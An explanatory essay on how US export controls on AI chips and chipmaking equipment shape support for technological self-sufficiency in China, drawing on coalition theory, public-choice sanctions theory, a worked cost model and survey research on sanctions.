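# How export controls affect domestic support for homegrown AI in the countries they target

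## What do export controls block, and who makes up a coalition for homegrown AI?

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods, software or technology to certain foreign buyers, or allows it only under licence. Since 2018 the United States has used such rules to keep Chinese organisations from buying the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and the machines needed to make equivalents at home. China's government had already set out in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for Congress, *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

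People disagree about how the controls have affected Chinese politics. Some critics argue that a ban gives Chinese companies and officials a new reason to back domestic technology, which strengthens the people who want China to catch up. Others reply that Beijing had already chosen self-reliance and was already pushing foreign firms out of its market wherever Chinese firms became able to replace them. The same control can ruin one Chinese company and enrich another, so judging between these views takes some knowledge of how companies make AI.

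### The layers of AI production

An AI model, the software behind a chatbot or a coding assistant, depends on a chain of suppliers. One company designs a chip, and another manufactures it on machines from specialist toolmakers. A memory maker provides the fast memory that sits beside the processor. A data-centre operator installs thousands of these chips, and a developer trains and runs the model on them. Very few companies can do any of these jobs at the most advanced level. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, has described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs to them. Export controls have the most effect on chokepoints, which are inputs that few suppliers make and that a buyer cannot quickly replace.

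American companies lead in chip design. Nvidia and AMD sell the best-known AI processors, and chip designers everywhere rely on software from American firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips. A Shanghai government investment company backs Biren, which designs processors to replace Nvidia's and AMD's, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

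The United States is weaker in manufacturing. Its share of world chip output fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, according to the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff*. Factories in Taiwan and South Korea, chiefly those of TSMC and Samsung, are the first to make each new generation of chips. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, makes Huawei's phone chips.

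China looked most exposed in chipmaking equipment when CSIS surveyed the field in late 2023. The Dutch company ASML holds a virtual monopoly on the most critical tool, the lithography machine that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and the Dutch government blocks sales of the most advanced version to China. Japanese firms hold near or total monopolies on several other tools, and the big American suppliers are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Engineers label chip generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, China's state-run Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a 28-nanometre lithography machine in 2023, when the frontier was two to three nanometres.

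AI processors spend much of their time waiting for data, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens that wait. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make HBM, and ChangXin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make it. Some experts regard HBM as the main obstacle to mass-producing Huawei's Ascend chips.

China is strongest at the top of the chain, in data centres and models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run the largest data centres in the world, but Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also run very large ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer, released a model built with Nvidia chips that roughly matched the leading American models. The US government has aimed nearly all its controls at chips and equipment. It issued a rule on exporting the trained parameters of American models in January 2025, but never enforced it.

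### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its oldest tool against Chinese technology companies is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that sellers need a licence to supply with controlled items. The list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 by March 2025, according to Mariani's *Export Controls Beyond Security*. A listing covers only the parts of a company that BIS names, so when Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a government-led consortium in 2020, Honor escaped the restrictions and went back to buying American technology. Listed companies can still buy controlled items if BIS grants a licence, and it reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

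Under performance thresholds, BIS sets a level of computing power, and any chip above it needs a licence for China, whoever the buyer is. Companies respond by designing chips that fall just under the threshold. After BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China whose chip-to-chip connections ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. A year later BIS rewrote the test around total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and performance density, which relates that figure to the chip's area. The new test covered the versions made for China, and Nvidia designed another, the H20.

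Thresholds can also determine how officials review an export license application. Since January 15, 2026, they have reviewed some chips for China case by case instead of presuming denial, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200, which is much stronger than the H20, falls below both limits.

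The foreign direct product rule carries American law into factories abroad. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for Huawei may contain no American parts, yet TSMC's production lines depend on American technology, and that is enough. The regulation itself, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, sets two tests:

- The item must be the direct product of specified American technology or software, or must come from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts.
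- The item must be going to a specified country or customer. In the Entity List version, the seller must know, for example, that the chip will go into something a designated company makes or orders.

An item that passes both tests falls under US export rules wherever it is, and other provisions determine whether the seller needs a licence. For most countries, including China, a separate provision generally covers foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of their value.

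The direct product rule matters a good deal for Chinese politics. If Washington stopped only American companies from selling, a Chinese buyer could turn to a Korean or Japanese one, and Chinese producers would gain little. When the rule covers foreign rivals too, the buyer must choose a domestic supplier, a weaker foreign product, or a smuggler, or do without.

### The main steps since 2018

- April 2018: BIS barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, for breaching a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. It lifted the ban that July.
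- May 2019: BIS put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List.
- May 2020: BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei.
- October 2022: BIS restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them for China as a whole.
- October 2023: BIS tightened the thresholds to catch the chips Nvidia had redesigned for China.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and listed 140 more organisations.
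- 2025: The Trump administration dropped a planned worldwide licensing system for AI chips, blocked the H20 and then approved it, and on December 8 announced that it would allow sales of the H200.
- January 2026: The H200 policy took legal effect.
- November 2026: BIS began requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, to stop what BIS (2026) called circumvention "through remote computing arrangements".

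### Who belongs to a self-sufficiency coalition

A self-sufficiency coalition is made up of the officials, companies, investors and researchers in a country who support replacing foreign technology with domestic technology. The political scientist Etel Solingen would call it inward-looking, unlike coalitions that gain from joining the world economy. A self-sufficiency coalition has no membership list, so outsiders have to infer who belongs from what people fund, buy and argue for.

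In China, the most likely members are people whose budgets or sales depend on replacing foreign technology. They include the managers of the state-run National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, and provincial governments such as Jiangsu's, which in 2023 committed $74 million a year to its chip firms. They also include subsidized chipmakers, 190 of which, all listed companies, reportedly shared $1.8 billion in direct subsidies in 2022. Domestic toolmakers have an interest too, because they struggle to win customers while those customers can buy from ASML or Applied Materials. University scientists have joined more recently. Beijing long put most of its money into factories because it assumed Western technology would remain available, but according to CSIS it now also spends heavily on chip research.

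The most likely opponents are the chip buyers. A company that trains AI models wants the best chip at the lowest price, and a worse domestic chip takes more time and engineers to use. In July 2026, Washington added ZTE, which it had cut off in 2018, to the list of approved H200 customers alongside Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, though Beijing keeps the final say over such purchases (Ferreira, 2026, *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*). Some officials have also doubted self-sufficiency on principle. Hu Qili, then minister of information industry, argued in 2000 that South Korea's chipmakers had grown rich by cooperating with the United States and Japan, and that China could not succeed by developing "behind closed doors".

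Many companies fit neither description, because they sell in one layer and buy in another. SMIC, the clearest case, gains business because Huawei can no longer order freely from TSMC, but it also needs foreign machines. In February 2023 it warned that trouble getting key equipment might delay mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant by one or two quarters. Such a company will tend to favour replacing the foreign products it competes with and to resist replacing those it depends on. Chinese chipmakers showed this dependence in 2023, when they rushed to stock up on Dutch and Japanese tools before those countries' controls took full effect.

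Buyers can switch to domestic products without liking them any better. If new US controls might suddenly cut off a foreign supplier, a worse local one can serve as insurance. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Whitney, 2024) found that the controls had increased both political and commercial pressure on Chinese chip companies to deliberately replace American technology. Purchases alone are therefore weak evidence of support, and it is hard to tell from outside which pressure led to them. For example, after Beijing barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips in May 2023, an operator that bought Chinese memory was obeying an order, whatever it thought of the policy.

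### Denial and coercion

A political reaction in the target country matters more for some trade restrictions than for others, depending on their purpose. In coercion, the restriction is a penalty meant to change the target's behaviour, and it ends when the target gives way. Capability denial is meant to keep a rival from having a technology at all, so no concession is supposed to end it.

The October 2022 controls were meant to deny China technology, and they set no conditions Beijing could meet to regain access to advanced chips. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, they aimed to cut China off from advanced AI chips and prevent it from making its own, while still allowing sales of less advanced products to protect American companies' revenue. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said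 that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible".

Since 2025 the line between export controls and coercive measures has blurred, because the United States has eased some controls in trades with China, which is how coercive measures usually end. In July 2025 BIS dropped a licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes a second trade that November, in which BIS suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to the affiliates of listed companies, and China suspended new rare-earth controls for the same period.

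Coercion and denial fail in different ways. Coercion depends on leaders choosing to give in, so a surge of support for defiance defeats it directly. Denial can succeed against a united and angry country as long as that country cannot build what it lacks. Anger threatens denial only indirectly, by bringing the money, talent and guaranteed customers that might produce a replacement. However, American officials intended the controls both to withhold chips and to slow China's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry. If the controls strengthened that drive, they worked against one of Washington's aims, even in years when they kept the best chips out of China.

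### Political support, innovation and a working substitute

The claim that export controls have backfired can mean three different things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of another. The coalition for homegrown AI may have grown stronger, which would show in budgets, procurement rules and companies that switch sides. Chinese organisations may be innovating more, which would show in research, patents and new designs. Or China may have a working substitute, meaning a product that does the same job as the foreign one, in the quantities buyers need and at a price they can afford, without depending on the same foreign suppliers further down the supply chain.

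A country can innovate in AI without becoming self-sufficient. In March 2025 researchers at Peking University announced a transistor that they said ran 40 percent faster than TSMC's three-nanometre devices on 10 percent less energy, but it isn't for sale in the quantities a data centre needs. DeepSeek's model was also innovative, but it ran on American hardware.

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, launched in 2023, shows how easily the three get mixed up. It carried an advanced seven-nanometre chip from SMIC, which helped advocates of self-sufficiency make their case, and Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, called Huawei's success "disturbing". But SMIC had reportedly made the chip on ASML lithography machines and other foreign tools, so the phone replaced a foreign chip while still depending on foreign equipment. Huawei also reportedly used shell companies to get TSMC to manufacture about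 two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that make up a processor, for its Ascend 910 line of AI chips. A count of Ascend chips is therefore an unreliable measure of Chinese manufacturing, because it includes some made in Taiwan.

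## Why might a foreign ban strengthen advocates of self-sufficiency?

A ban on exports to a country changes what its companies pay for technology and what its officials expect of foreign suppliers. Either change can draw people into the self-sufficiency coalition or drive them out of it. Two bodies of theory help explain which happens. Etel Solingen's work on coalitions explains why some ruling coalitions benefit when foreigners refuse to trade with them. The public-choice account of sanctions, which the economists William Kaempfer and Anton Lowenberg began in the 1980s, explains how a ban shifts money and influence between groups inside the target country.

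### Coalitions for and against the world economy

In *Mapping Internationalization* (2001), Solingen sorts ruling coalitions by their attitude to open trade and investment and to international security agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Internationalizing coalitions favour both. Their typical members are competitive exporters, people tied to international finance, buyers of imported goods, and the ministries and central banks that run economic reforms. Inward-looking coalitions, which she then called "backlash", oppose both. They draw on state-owned and uncompetitive firms, the agencies that hand out import licences, arms industries and nationalist movements. Hybrid coalitions mix groups from the two camps.

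State-employed scientists tend to side with inward-looking politicians, especially if they work on weapons, but Solingen expects more of them to stop supporting those politicians as an open economy offers them private jobs. A ban that shrinks the foreign-linked part of the economy should therefore slow this shift.

Solingen's theory also explains why foreign pressure can help the leaders it targets. Inward-looking leaders follow policies that frighten investors and neighbours, and foreign governments may respond by denying them aid and technology. These leaders' coalitions "thrive with such responses, at least in the short and medium terms", because coalition members already want state enterprise, import controls and domestic substitutes for foreign goods. Being denied foreign goods gives them some of what they would otherwise have to win from opponents at home.

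Solingen compared 98 coalitions that governed 19 states between 1948 and 1993. Imports plus exports averaged 88 percent of GDP under internationalizing coalitions, 52 percent under hybrids and 38 percent under inward-looking ones, although the gap between the last two was not statistically significant. The figures support her claim that the types behave differently, but they don't show whether inward-looking coalitions grew stronger after foreigners denied them technology, which is what matters for export controls.

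Solingen (2020) applied the theory to China in *(Re)Evaluating the Politics of Global Supply Chains*, calling the first Trump administration's trade and technology war "a gift to China's revitalized inward-looking camp". She doubted that this camp could bring prosperity through self-sufficiency, and warned that outsiders find the balance between China's camps especially hard to judge under Xi Jinping. In a later interview with Kuo (2025), *Economic Statecraft and Supply Chains in the Asia-Pacific*, she dated Xi's turn towards self-reliance to the early 2010s, before the American measures. If she is right on both points, the controls strengthened a camp that was already in power.

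### Sanctions as a transfer between groups

Public-choice economists study politics as a market in which groups spend money and effort to get the policies they want. Kaempfer and Lowenberg applied this method to sanctions in *The Theory of International Economic Sanctions* (1988). In *Sanctioning South Africa* (1989), they described sanctions as a form of regulation that lowers total income but also moves income from some groups to others, both in the target country and in the country that imposes them. They argued that small groups of producers usually out-lobby large groups of consumers because a small group can make sure that every member contributes.

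The argument that buyers are too scattered to lobby fits AI chips badly. The biggest Chinese buyers are a handful of very large companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which can organize as easily as chipmakers can. If they lose the debate over self-sufficiency, it will probably be for another reason.

*Alternatives to Comprehensive Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 2000) explains how sanctions can affect a country's policies by changing who has money. A policy's supporters and opponents each buy as much influence as they can afford. Sanctions can weaken the policy by making its supporters poorer, or by making the policy more expensive if it depends on imported technology. They can also strengthen it by making its opponents poorer. A ban could therefore strengthen advocates of self-sufficiency in China even if it made the country poorer overall, as long as their share of its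 income grew.

Kaempfer and Lowenberg add an effect that works through information. Opponents of apartheid in South Africa, for example, could recruit more easily by pointing to foreign sanctions as proof that they had allies abroad. A chip ban instead gives evidence to advocates of self-sufficiency, because their opponents in China have usually argued that foreign suppliers are reliable, and the ban suggests they were wrong.

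These theories imply that protection rents, insurance and a shared warning should all enlarge the self-sufficiency coalition. The loss of foreign inputs should weaken it, or at least reduce what it can achieve with its money.

### Protection rents

A protection rent is the extra profit a domestic producer earns because foreign competitors are kept out. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling its best chips in China, some buyers turn to Huawei or Biren, which can then sell more chips or charge more for them. This extra profit pays for engineers, factories and lobbying, and gives local governments jobs and tax revenue to defend. After a few years, the producer has a reason to want foreign rivals kept out even if Washington lifts the ban, and may ask its own government for purchasing rules that have the same effect.

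Officials can also gain from a foreign ban. Gutmann, Neuenkirch and Neumeier (2024) note in *Political Economy of International Sanctions* that a government can profit from sanctions if it controls an industry that the sanctions shield from foreign competition. China's government has large stakes in its chip industry, so the same officials can set policy and own part of the industry it protects.

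Who collects the extra profit created by a ban depends on how many countries join it. When the United States alone restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s, farmers in Canada, Australia and Argentina sold more and took much of the gain. Kaempfer and Lowenberg argue that if all the sellers of a product join, more of the profit goes to people inside the target country. The foreign direct product rule tends to shift profit the same way, since it leaves fewer foreign companies to collect it.

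However, Kaempfer and Lowenberg have in mind mostly traders and smugglers inside the target country. Smugglers of Nvidia chips are unlikely allies for a Chinese chipmaker, because they gain from the ban but would lose from a good Chinese substitute. So a high black-market price for foreign chips is evidence that someone is earning rents, but not that the self-sufficiency coalition is.

### Insurance against a cutoff

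Buyers who gain nothing from a ban can still move towards domestic suppliers because they fear the next one. An example with invented numbers shows when this makes sense. Suppose a unit of computing costs F = 100 on foreign chips and D = 160 on domestic ones. A company that loses access to foreign chips must pay the domestic price, and it also loses L = 240 while its engineers rewrite software and its projects wait.

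Let p be the chance of a cutoff. Staying with foreign chips costs (1 − p)F + p(D + L) on average. Switching now costs D whether or not a cutoff comes. Switching is cheaper when

p > (D − F) / (D − F + L)

Suppose foreign chips cost 100, domestic chips cost 160, and a ban would cost a company that relies on foreign chips another 300. Domestic chips then have the lower expected cost if the risk of a ban is above 60/300, or 20 percent. A company that puts the risk at 10 percent expects to pay 130 with foreign chips, so it stays with them. A company that puts it at 25 percent expects to pay 175, so it buys domestic chips for 160, even if its managers think those chips are worse in every way.

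Early orders can then lower the domestic price, as producers spread their fixed costs over more chips, fix faults and improve their software. If D falls to 140, the threshold drops to 40/280, or about 14 percent. If Washington then eases its controls and buyers cut their estimate of the risk to 15 percent, foreign chips cost 142 on average, so buyers stay with domestic ones at 140. At the original domestic price, they would have gone back to foreign chips.

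The margin is thin, and a price cut or a stockpile could reverse the result. If Nvidia cut its price to 90, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent and the same buyer would return. A company that had stored enough foreign chips to cut its loss from 240 to 60 would not switch at the original prices until the risk reached 50 percent. This may be one reason Chinese firms have rushed to stock up before new controls, and a large stockpile should delay both the political and economic effects of a ban.

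*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a world in which one dominant country can threaten to withhold an important input. Other governments prepare for this by subsidizing domestic alternatives or restricting the foreign product. In the simplest version of the model, applied to American financial services, every country ends up relying entirely on its own inferior system. All of them would have been better off without the threats and the preparations against them. The dominant country can therefore gain by committing to use less coercion, because others then stay in its network.

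This advice suits a country that wants customers to stay dependent so that it can extract concessions from them. A country that wants to limit another's capabilities has no use for such a promise, because it plans to withhold the technology anyway. But the buyer's reasoning still applies, because it depends on how likely a cutoff is, not why it happens. If anything, denial makes insurance more attractive, because the buyer can't end the cutoff by making concessions.

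Clayton and colleagues also find that a supplier's leverage falls quickly once a small alternative exists. A supplier with 95 percent of a market has far more power than one with 85 percent, because the additional ten percentage points held by rivals give a medium-sized customer another place to buy. A self-sufficiency coalition could therefore reduce a foreign supplier's leverage substantially without matching Nvidia's output, which makes its case easier to argue early on.

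*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) gives another reason why buyers may not come back. In the model, one advanced supplier keeps weaker rivals out of the market by undercutting any offer they make. A ban stops the leading supplier from making a counteroffer, so the buyer and a rival spend money adapting to each other. The rival remains when the ban ends, and the leading supplier permanently loses its monopoly. The effect can be stronger in an industry with economies of scale, because the ban gives the rival time to collect the orders it needs.

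Park's result holds only if a rival supplier is good enough for the buyer to profit from switching. A long ban makes such a rival easier to find, because an initially weak one has more time to earn back what it spends on catching up. He also finds that the ban is effective if the home government can persuade nearly all potential suppliers to join, or if the suppliers collude. He doesn't distinguish between domestic and foreign rivals, so Chinese buyers could behave as he predicts by switching to a Korean supplier, which would do little for the self-sufficiency coalition.

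The chance of a cutoff also matters outside China, even among allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reviews earlier controls on strategic technology and describes a case in which "the mere possibility of denial" led allies and rivals alike to build their own alternatives. A government can therefore prompt other countries to build alternatives as insurance without banning anything.

### A shared warning

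Officials may disagree about self-sufficiency for years because nobody can prove how likely a cutoff is. Those who share Hu Qili's view from 2000, that chipmakers grow rich by cooperating with foreigners, can point to decades of uninterrupted supply, while their opponents can point only to a danger that hasn't happened. Solingen argues that when people can't tell how openness will affect them, many take mixed positions and are especially swayed by leaders' rhetoric. A ban shows all of these people at once that foreign supply can be cut off.

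A foreign ban can settle a policy dispute even if officials still disagree widely about the risk. If the insurance formula favours domestic chips once the chance of a cutoff exceeds 20 percent, a ministry that puts the chance at 5 percent will oppose them and one that puts it at 25 percent will support them. If Washington then cuts off a leading Chinese company and the ministries' estimates rise to 30 and 60 percent, both will favour domestic chips.

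This differs from the "rally-around-the-flag" effect, in which citizens support their government more because they feel the country is under attack. A rally may fade with public feeling, but a warning affects officials' beliefs, which can outlast the anger and even the ban. A government that has cut off supplies once can do it again. The two effects will often appear together, so a burst of patriotic buying is poor evidence for either one alone.

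CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limited China's short-term access to the most advanced technology but helped to produce a "more unified, urgent" drive for self-sufficiency. A shared warning should produce that kind of unity, but rents and insurance could also have done so by giving companies and agencies separate reasons to want self-sufficiency.

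The warning that American supply is unsafe should be strongest the first time. By the fifth round of controls, few officials are left to persuade, and any further effect would have to come through prices. Officials who accept the warning might build domestic factories, but they might also buy from other countries, stockpile or seek a deal with Washington. Even if they agree on self-sufficiency, they can still fight over which companies should receive the money.

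### The loss of inputs

A country that wants to replace foreign technology usually needs other foreign technology to do it, such as the machines SMIC uses and the high-bandwidth memory Huawei buys. Bans on these inputs make self-sufficiency more expensive. Kaempfer and Lowenberg expect lost technology to weaken a policy directly only when it raises the policy's cost in this way. They suggest that restricted access to technology may have delayed the production of nuclear weapons in India and Pakistan by decades.

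In the insurance example, losing inputs raises D, the domestic cost. If a shortage of tools and memory pushed D from 160 to 220, the threshold for switching would rise from 20 percent to 33 percent, and some nervous buyers would accept the risk of relying on foreign chips.

Chinese chipmakers face a severe shortage of capacity. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and cites a forecast of 2.2 percent for 2027. Nvidia's own output is growing very fast, so Chinese companies could fall further behind and still make more chips each year.

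FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, argues that computing power is now the main limit on Chinese AI. It says that Huawei's Ascend chips have less memory bandwidth, weaker connections between chips and immature software, and that Chinese founders say the controls hold them back more than a lack of money or engineers does. These complaints could build support for either imports or self-sufficiency, because a founder who can't get chips may ask Beijing to let in more foreign ones or may conclude that the country needs to make its own.

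The effect should also weaken with time. Gutmann and colleagues attribute most of the cost of sanctions to adjustment, and this cost falls as companies find new suppliers and change how they produce. How quickly that happens depends on the technology. American controls on strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000, partly because anyone could copy the software at almost no cost, which isn't possible with a lithography machine.

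Tighter export controls may be harder to evade, but they may also speed up the rival's own innovation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire for this reason, while very loose ones let buyers get around them. The balance between these effects will differ from company to company, because companies occupy different places in the supply chain.

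### Who gains when a ban covers both chips and tools

A ban on chips protects Chinese chipmakers. A ban on chipmaking tools protects Chinese toolmakers, but for chipmakers it works like a tax. Trade economists have a formula for adding up such effects, called effective protection. It measures how far a set of trade barriers changes a producer's value added, which is what remains from sales after paying for inputs and has to cover wages and profit:

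effective protection = (output protection − a × input cost rise) / (1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of inputs in the value of output. Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip for 100 and spends 50 on inputs, so that *a* is 0.5 and its value added is 50. Suppose a ban on foreign chips then lets it charge 140, which is 40 percent protection.

- If a ban on tools raises its input costs by 30 percent, inputs cost 65 and value added rises to 75. Effective protection is +50 percent.
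- If input costs rise by 100 percent, inputs cost 100 and value added falls to 40. Effective protection is −20 percent.

The chipmaker should be better off with both bans than with neither unless its input costs rise by more than 80 percent, in which case it would be worse off even though it could sell every chip it makes.

The same reasoning applies along the rest of the supply chain. A company that trains AI models buys chips, so a chip ban raises its costs without protecting what it sells. If chips make up half the value of its product and cost 60 percent more, as in the insurance example, its effective protection is −60 percent. A Chinese toolmaker gains from the ban on foreign tools until Washington also bans the foreign parts that the toolmaker uses in its machines. Each time the bans extend one step further up the chain, they benefit a new group and reduce the gains of the previous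 one.

The formula is a rough guide. It assumes that producers can't change their mix of inputs, and it treats tools as something they use up, whereas a factory runs a machine for years. A chipmaker with a full set of foreign tools may therefore benefit from a chip ban long before the tool ban hurts it. If no substitute for a tool exists at any price, the producer can't expand, which a percentage doesn't describe well. Subsidies can also make up for a company's losses from the controls, so its support for self-sufficiency may depend on the state's money as much as on the controls.

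### What each channel predicts

The channels predict different behaviour, both while the controls are in force and after they ease.

| Channel | Who should change position | If controls ease | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection rents | Producers whose foreign rivals have gone | They lobby to keep foreign products out | Their sales and profits don't rise, or they accept the rivals' return |
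| Insurance | Buyers, including those who prefer foreign products | They keep some domestic orders by choice while they still fear a cutoff | They return fully to foreign suppliers although the risk remains high |
| Shared warning | Officials who had favoured buying abroad | Budgets and targets stay, because the belief remains | Officials go on arguing as before, or policy had already changed before the ban |
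| Loss of inputs | Producers and AI developers short of tools, memory or chips | They buy foreign products in volume | Output and quality improve as fast as in products that no ban affects |

A strong self-sufficiency coalition in a country under export controls may have existed before the controls, so finding one is not enough to support any of these predictions. In *Sanctions, Statecraft, and Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2012 IGCC interview, Solingen pointed out that inward-looking regimes are both the most frequent targets of sanctions and the most resistant to them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* traces this to a selection effect. Leaders who depend heavily on the United States don't start nuclear programmes, so Washington mostly sanctions regimes that can withstand it. Washington likewise restricted chip exports to China partly because China was already trying to build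 its own industry. A fair test has to examine when support for self-sufficiency grew relative to the controls, or compare companies and products that the controls hit with similar ones that they missed.

The rent and insurance explanations are easier to tell apart when Washington relaxes the controls. If buyers are insuring themselves against renewed controls, they will keep ordering some domestic chips even when nobody requires it. If rents are the main force, buyers will try to return to Nvidia while Chinese chipmakers press the government to stop them. A government order to buy Chinese chips produces the same purchases in both cases, so the best evidence is what buyers asked for before the order.

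## What does research on sanctions say about when pressure backfires?

Researchers have studied economic sanctions for far longer than chip controls and have many more cases to compare. According to Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, the number of sanctions programmes in force worldwide rose from about 200 to about 600 in the decade to 2023, and sanctions of some type affect 27 percent of world trade. Governments usually impose sanctions to change another government's behaviour, whereas the chip controls mainly withhold a capability, so only some of the findings apply to AI.

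### Rhodesia and the rally effect

In November 1965 the white minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain, and many countries responded by restricting trade. Two months later the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung interviewed Rhodesians, mostly businessmen, about the effects. In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions*, Galtung (1967) criticized what he called the naive theory, that economic hardship turns people against their leaders. He thought hardship imposed from outside could also rally people around the flag, at least for a while. Shops in the capital displayed posters of determined men in uniform tightening their belts, and newspapers printed a photograph of the prime minister, Ian Smith, on a bicycle.

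Galtung also noticed a shift in prestige among white Rhodesians. Observers told him that about 20,000 of them opposed the government, chiefly journalists, bankers, industrialists, lawyers and teachers, though he had no solid data to confirm this. He thought these people lost standing to farmers because a country under siege needs food more than their services, and that this might give more influence to groups that favoured stricter segregation. Hard-liners could therefore gain influence without converting any opponents. By the same logic, a chip ban should raise the standing of engineers who can make chips at home, even among officials who feel no anger at Washington.

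Galtung's evidence was early and informal, and the sanctions on Rhodesia had large gaps. He cited calculations that restrictions on Rhodesia's exports were wholly ineffective in South Africa and 45 percent effective in the United States. Hawkins (1967), in *The Rhodesian economy under sanctions*, saw signs that the economy was starting to grow again after 20 months of sanctions. People may find it easier to unite against sanctions that don't hurt much.

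In *Manipulating the market*, Rowe (2001) disputed that the rally in Rhodesia was spontaneous. According to Drury's (2002) review of the book, Rowe found that the government had built the unity itself. One chapter covers "the political capture" of the tobacco industry, which was Rhodesia's main exporter and had a great deal to lose from a boycott. If Rowe is right, foreign pressure gives a government an opportunity to build support, but officials still have to win over the groups that the pressure hurts.

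### Survey evidence on the rally effect

Survey experiments can help separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of a government's own efforts. Researchers remind a random group of respondents about the sanctions, then compare their answers with those of people who received no reminder. Frye (2017), in *Do Economic Sanctions Cause a Rally around the Flag?*, did this with 2,000 Russians in November 2016 and another 1,600 in January 2017. He asked them to rate their support for Russia's leadership from 1 to 5, and these were the averages:

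| Reminder before the question | November 2016 | January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 3.59 |
| US sanctions | 3.40 | 3.71 |
| EU sanctions | 3.46 | – |
| US sanctions in response to the annexation of Crimea | – | 3.95 |

The rise from 3.59 to 3.71 was not statistically significant, but the rise to 3.95 was. Frye concluded that Russians were rallying around the annexation, which was very popular, rather than in response to the sanctions it provoked. Reminding respondents of US sanctions did lower their average rating of the United States, from 2.10 to 1.92 in the first survey. The published version, *Economic Sanctions and Public Opinion*, adds that some groups withdrew support from their own government.

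However, Russians had already lived under sanctions for two years, so most of them learned nothing new from a reminder. If support jumped in 2014 and stayed high, the 3.52 would already include that jump, and the experiment would not detect it. Frye also points out that the Kremlin may have found it harder to mobilize the public against these sanctions because they targeted particular firms and individuals.

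In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries*, Grossman, Manekin and Margalit (2018) found that even a mild measure, the European Union's 2015 decision to label goods produced in the West Bank, increased Israelis' support for hardline policies and hostility towards Europe. The labels cost the Israeli public very little, so economic pain probably doesn't explain the reaction. In a separate survey experiment, respondents were likely to support concessions only if a key strategic ally imposed a comprehensive boycott.

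A Russian cut in gas exports to Ukraine more closely resembles a chip ban, because a supplier withheld something its customers needed. Seitz and Zazzaro (2019), in *Sanctions and Public Opinion*, compared opinions before and after the dispute, which also sharply raised gas prices. They found that Ukrainians affected by the price increase were significantly more likely to move towards the Western-style political and economic systems that their government preferred. The cutoff changed opinions about which direction the country should take, as advocates of self-sufficiency would hope. But these Ukrainians moved towards other foreign partners, so the case doesn't show that a cutoff makes people want to do without foreign partners altogether.

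The largest shifts come from Iran, where the evidence for what caused them is weaker. Farzanegan and Gholipour (2026), in *Economic Sanctions and Nationalist Solidarity*, compared national surveys from 2005, before the heaviest sanctions, and 2020, when sanctions were harshest. The share of Iranians with a great deal of confidence in the armed forces rose from 21.4 to 70.2 percent, while the share with the same confidence in the government rose only from 16.9 to 18.9 percent. The share who were very proud of their nationality rose from 62.8 to 83.5 percent, and most of that increase remained after controls for age, income, religiosity and other traits. In Russia, which also came under sanctions between the two surveys, the share who were very proud of their nationality stayed at 44.2 percent.

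Farzanegan and Gholipour acknowledge that two surveys cannot prove causation, but they treat the sanctions as the only major external shock of the period. At least one other occurred in January 2020, when the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's best-known general. The second survey took place that March and April, so his death alone could have raised confidence in the army.

### Producers who want protection to last

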